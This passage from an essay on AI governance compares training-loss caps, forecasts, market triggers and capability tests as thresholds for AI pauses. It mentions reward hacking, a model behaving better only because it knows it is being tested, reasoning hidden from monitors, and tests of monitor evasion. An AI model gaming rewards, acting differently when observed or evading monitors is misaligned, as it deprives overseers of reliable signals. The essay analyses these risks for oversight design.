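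How much warning a limit would give depends on how fast loss is falling. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the slower rate, OpenAI would take about 17 months to reach 0.70. At the faster rate, it would take about two and a half months, which is very little time to invent a new way of monitoring AI. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used little text for the test.

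Companies cannot yet compare their loss figures directly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve, which fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.225 for its best internal one. These figures are much lower than OpenAI's, but each company measures loss on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes.

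The companies also divide text into fragments differently. Suppose two models both give the same word a probability of one in sixteen. A model that treats the word as one fragment has a loss of 2.77, while one that splits it into two fragments, each with a probability of one in four, has a loss of only 1.39 per fragment. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more fragments per word, so a simple comparison would make its models look closer to a limit than they are.

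Measuring loss per character on the same text would solve this. An outside body could keep the text secret and test every company's models on it, if the companies gave that body access to the models right after pretraining.

### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but opposes basing a limit on it alone, because it does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows the figures that 机器之心 reports for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and adjusts for their difficulty.

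| Model | Training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. It predicts capability scores from loss and release date for 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52 percent as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

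If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. The developers in the study were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would put more effort into everything else, so the slowdown could be smaller. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and came out less than a year later. The jump came with the arrival of reasoning models, so it may be unusual, but it shows how fast a leading developer can advance without better pretraining.

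Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how it finishes pretraining, or give the model an additional goal besides predicting text, and then recover the lost performance through reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To lower its score on a broad capability index, by contrast, it would have to make its product worse or lie about the result.

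Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Loss averages the logarithms of the model's probabilities, so assigning zero probability to a single correct token makes it infinite. An inspector would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, although a developer could easily sabotage it on a particular text. In the earlier model of hidden crossings, the width of the safety buffer depended on how hard it was to cheat, and a nearly effortless method would defeat almost any buffer.

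Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want, and any of the thousands of training tasks Anthropic uses might contain such a flaw. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for its largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as a sign that stronger pretraining makes models easier to align.

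Four models from one company are weak evidence for this, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being observed. Better pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects AI monitors to improve too.

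### Acting on a forecast

A forecast can give a developer time to prepare safeguards before a capability arrives. Suppose the safeguards take nine months to build and cost 10, and lacking them when the capability arrives would cause a loss of 100 in the same units. The developer should start once the chance that the capability arrives within nine months is above 10 percent, because the expected loss from waiting then exceeds the cost of the safeguards. If it waited until that chance reached 50 percent, the capability would arrive before the safeguards about half the time.

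A trigger at 10 percent will often seem to give a false alarm, since nine times out of ten the capability will not arrive within nine months. The safeguards will still be useful if it arrives later, but the time lost to an unnecessary halt cannot be recovered.

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts thought it unlikely that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave it an even lower chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

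A trigger that depended on either group calling that result likely would probably have fired late, though one question is weak evidence about forecasters in general. A developer's own staff may know more about its coming models. But if predicting rapid progress required a burdensome response, those staff would have a reason to predict slower progress, just as European governments had a reason to forecast small deficits.

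Statistical methods leave less room for such judgements. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting AI agents' test scores. Some predicted the score directly from a model's release date or training compute, while others first predicted its general ability and used that to predict the score. The researchers checked the methods against past results, and an outsider could do the same before a developer tied a commitment to one of them. Because these methods extend past trends, they can miss a sudden change like the one in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

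Some rules already depend partly on forecasts. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes expected progress, and the European duty to notify the Commission can begin when a developer learns that a model will pass the threshold. In both cases, the developer makes the prediction. No AI company appears to have tied a commitment to a forecast by an outside panel or a market.

### Why market forecasts can undermine themselves

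Traders lose money if they are wrong, which gives them a reason to avoid bias, but a market price that triggers a response also reflects what they expect the response to do. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), by Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott, analyses this problem for regulators who use share prices to decide when to help a troubled bank.

Suppose a regulator wants to help any bank worth less than 50, and its help adds 20 to the bank's value. A bank worth 40 will trade at 60 if investors expect help, and so will a healthy bank worth 60. The regulator can't tell them apart by price. If it doesn't help banks that trade at 60, investors will stop expecting help and the weak bank's price will fall to 40. But the regulator can then see from the price that the bank needs help, so investors should expect it after all. The price is useful only if the regulator has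 enough information of its own to tell the two banks apart. Market information therefore works best alongside inspection and cannot replace it.

A prediction market on AI could have the same problem. Suppose traders bet on whether AI will cause a disaster, and developers must pause if the price implies a chance above 20 percent. The true chance is 30 percent without a pause and 5 percent with one. No price is then consistent with the decision it leads to. If traders expect a pause, the price should imply a 5 percent chance, which is too low to trigger one. If they expect no pause, it should imply a 30 percent chance, which triggers one.

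A market forecast is a safer trigger when the response does not affect the event being forecast. For example, traders could bet on when a model will pass a certain test, and the response could be to prepare safeguards, which would leave that date largely unchanged. A halt would delay the event, so the price would partly reflect whether traders expected a halt. The market could instead cancel all bets if a pause occurs, so that the price reflects only the danger without a pause. But traders would then have no money at stake when the price is high enough to cause a pause, and someone who wants a pause could push the price up and get their money back.

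*On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang, 2015) examines a related difficulty with bonds that turn into shares when a bank's share price falls to a set level. Suppose a bank has 10 shares and owes 10 to its bondholders, and the bonds turn into 10 new shares if the share price falls to 5. If the bank is worth 65 before it repays the bonds, each share is worth 5.50 as long as investors expect no conversion. But if they expect conversion, 20 shares will divide the 65, so each is worth 3.25 and the bonds convert. Because the outcome depends on what investors expect, a rumour could trigger conversion even if the bank's value has not changed.

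With different terms, there may be no stable price. If the bonds converted into only one new share and the bank were worth 58, each share would be worth 4.80 without conversion, which is low enough to require conversion, but about 5.27 after it, which is too high. Sundaresan and Wang found that a single stable price exists only if investors do not expect conversion to move wealth between shareholders and bondholders. In this example, the bonds would have to convert into two shares, worth 10 in total at a price of 5. An AI trigger would rarely meet such a condition, because a pause moves revenue from one company to its rivals. A trigger based on a developer's own share price would be especially vulnerable, because investors who feared a costly pause could cause one by selling their shares.

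### Comparison with capability tests

The table compares these trigger variables with tests of what a model can do.

| Trigger variable | Lead time | How a developer could manipulate it | What outsiders can check | Closeness to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | before training starts | stay below the limit with more efficient methods, or under-report | chips, electricity and training records | weakest, and weakening as methods improve |
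| Training loss | after pretraining, before later training | make the loss look worse at almost no cost | the result on a shared text, if they have access to the model | broad ability, without gains from reinforcement learning |
| Forecast | months or years | shade its own prediction, or trade in a small market | the forecaster's past record, but not the new prediction | can concern the harm itself, but only as a guess |
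| Capability test | little without a safety buffer | use weak elicitation | the score, if they can run the test | closest of the measurements |

Triggers that give earlier notice are less closely linked to harm. A regulator can count the chips in a data centre without seeing the model, but the count is weak evidence of whether the model could help a novice build a weapon. A test can provide much better evidence, but only after the developer has trained a model that someone might steal or misuse.

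Kaplan proposes combining training loss, as an early warning, with a capability index measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is speeding up research and how much of that work people still direct. Evaluators working inside each company would test unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Combining measures would still require a rule for cases where they conflict, as they did for GPT-4.5 and o3. If any one measure could trigger the response, false alarms would become more common, but if all of them had to cross their thresholds, a developer could prevent the response by manipulating whichever was easiest to distort.
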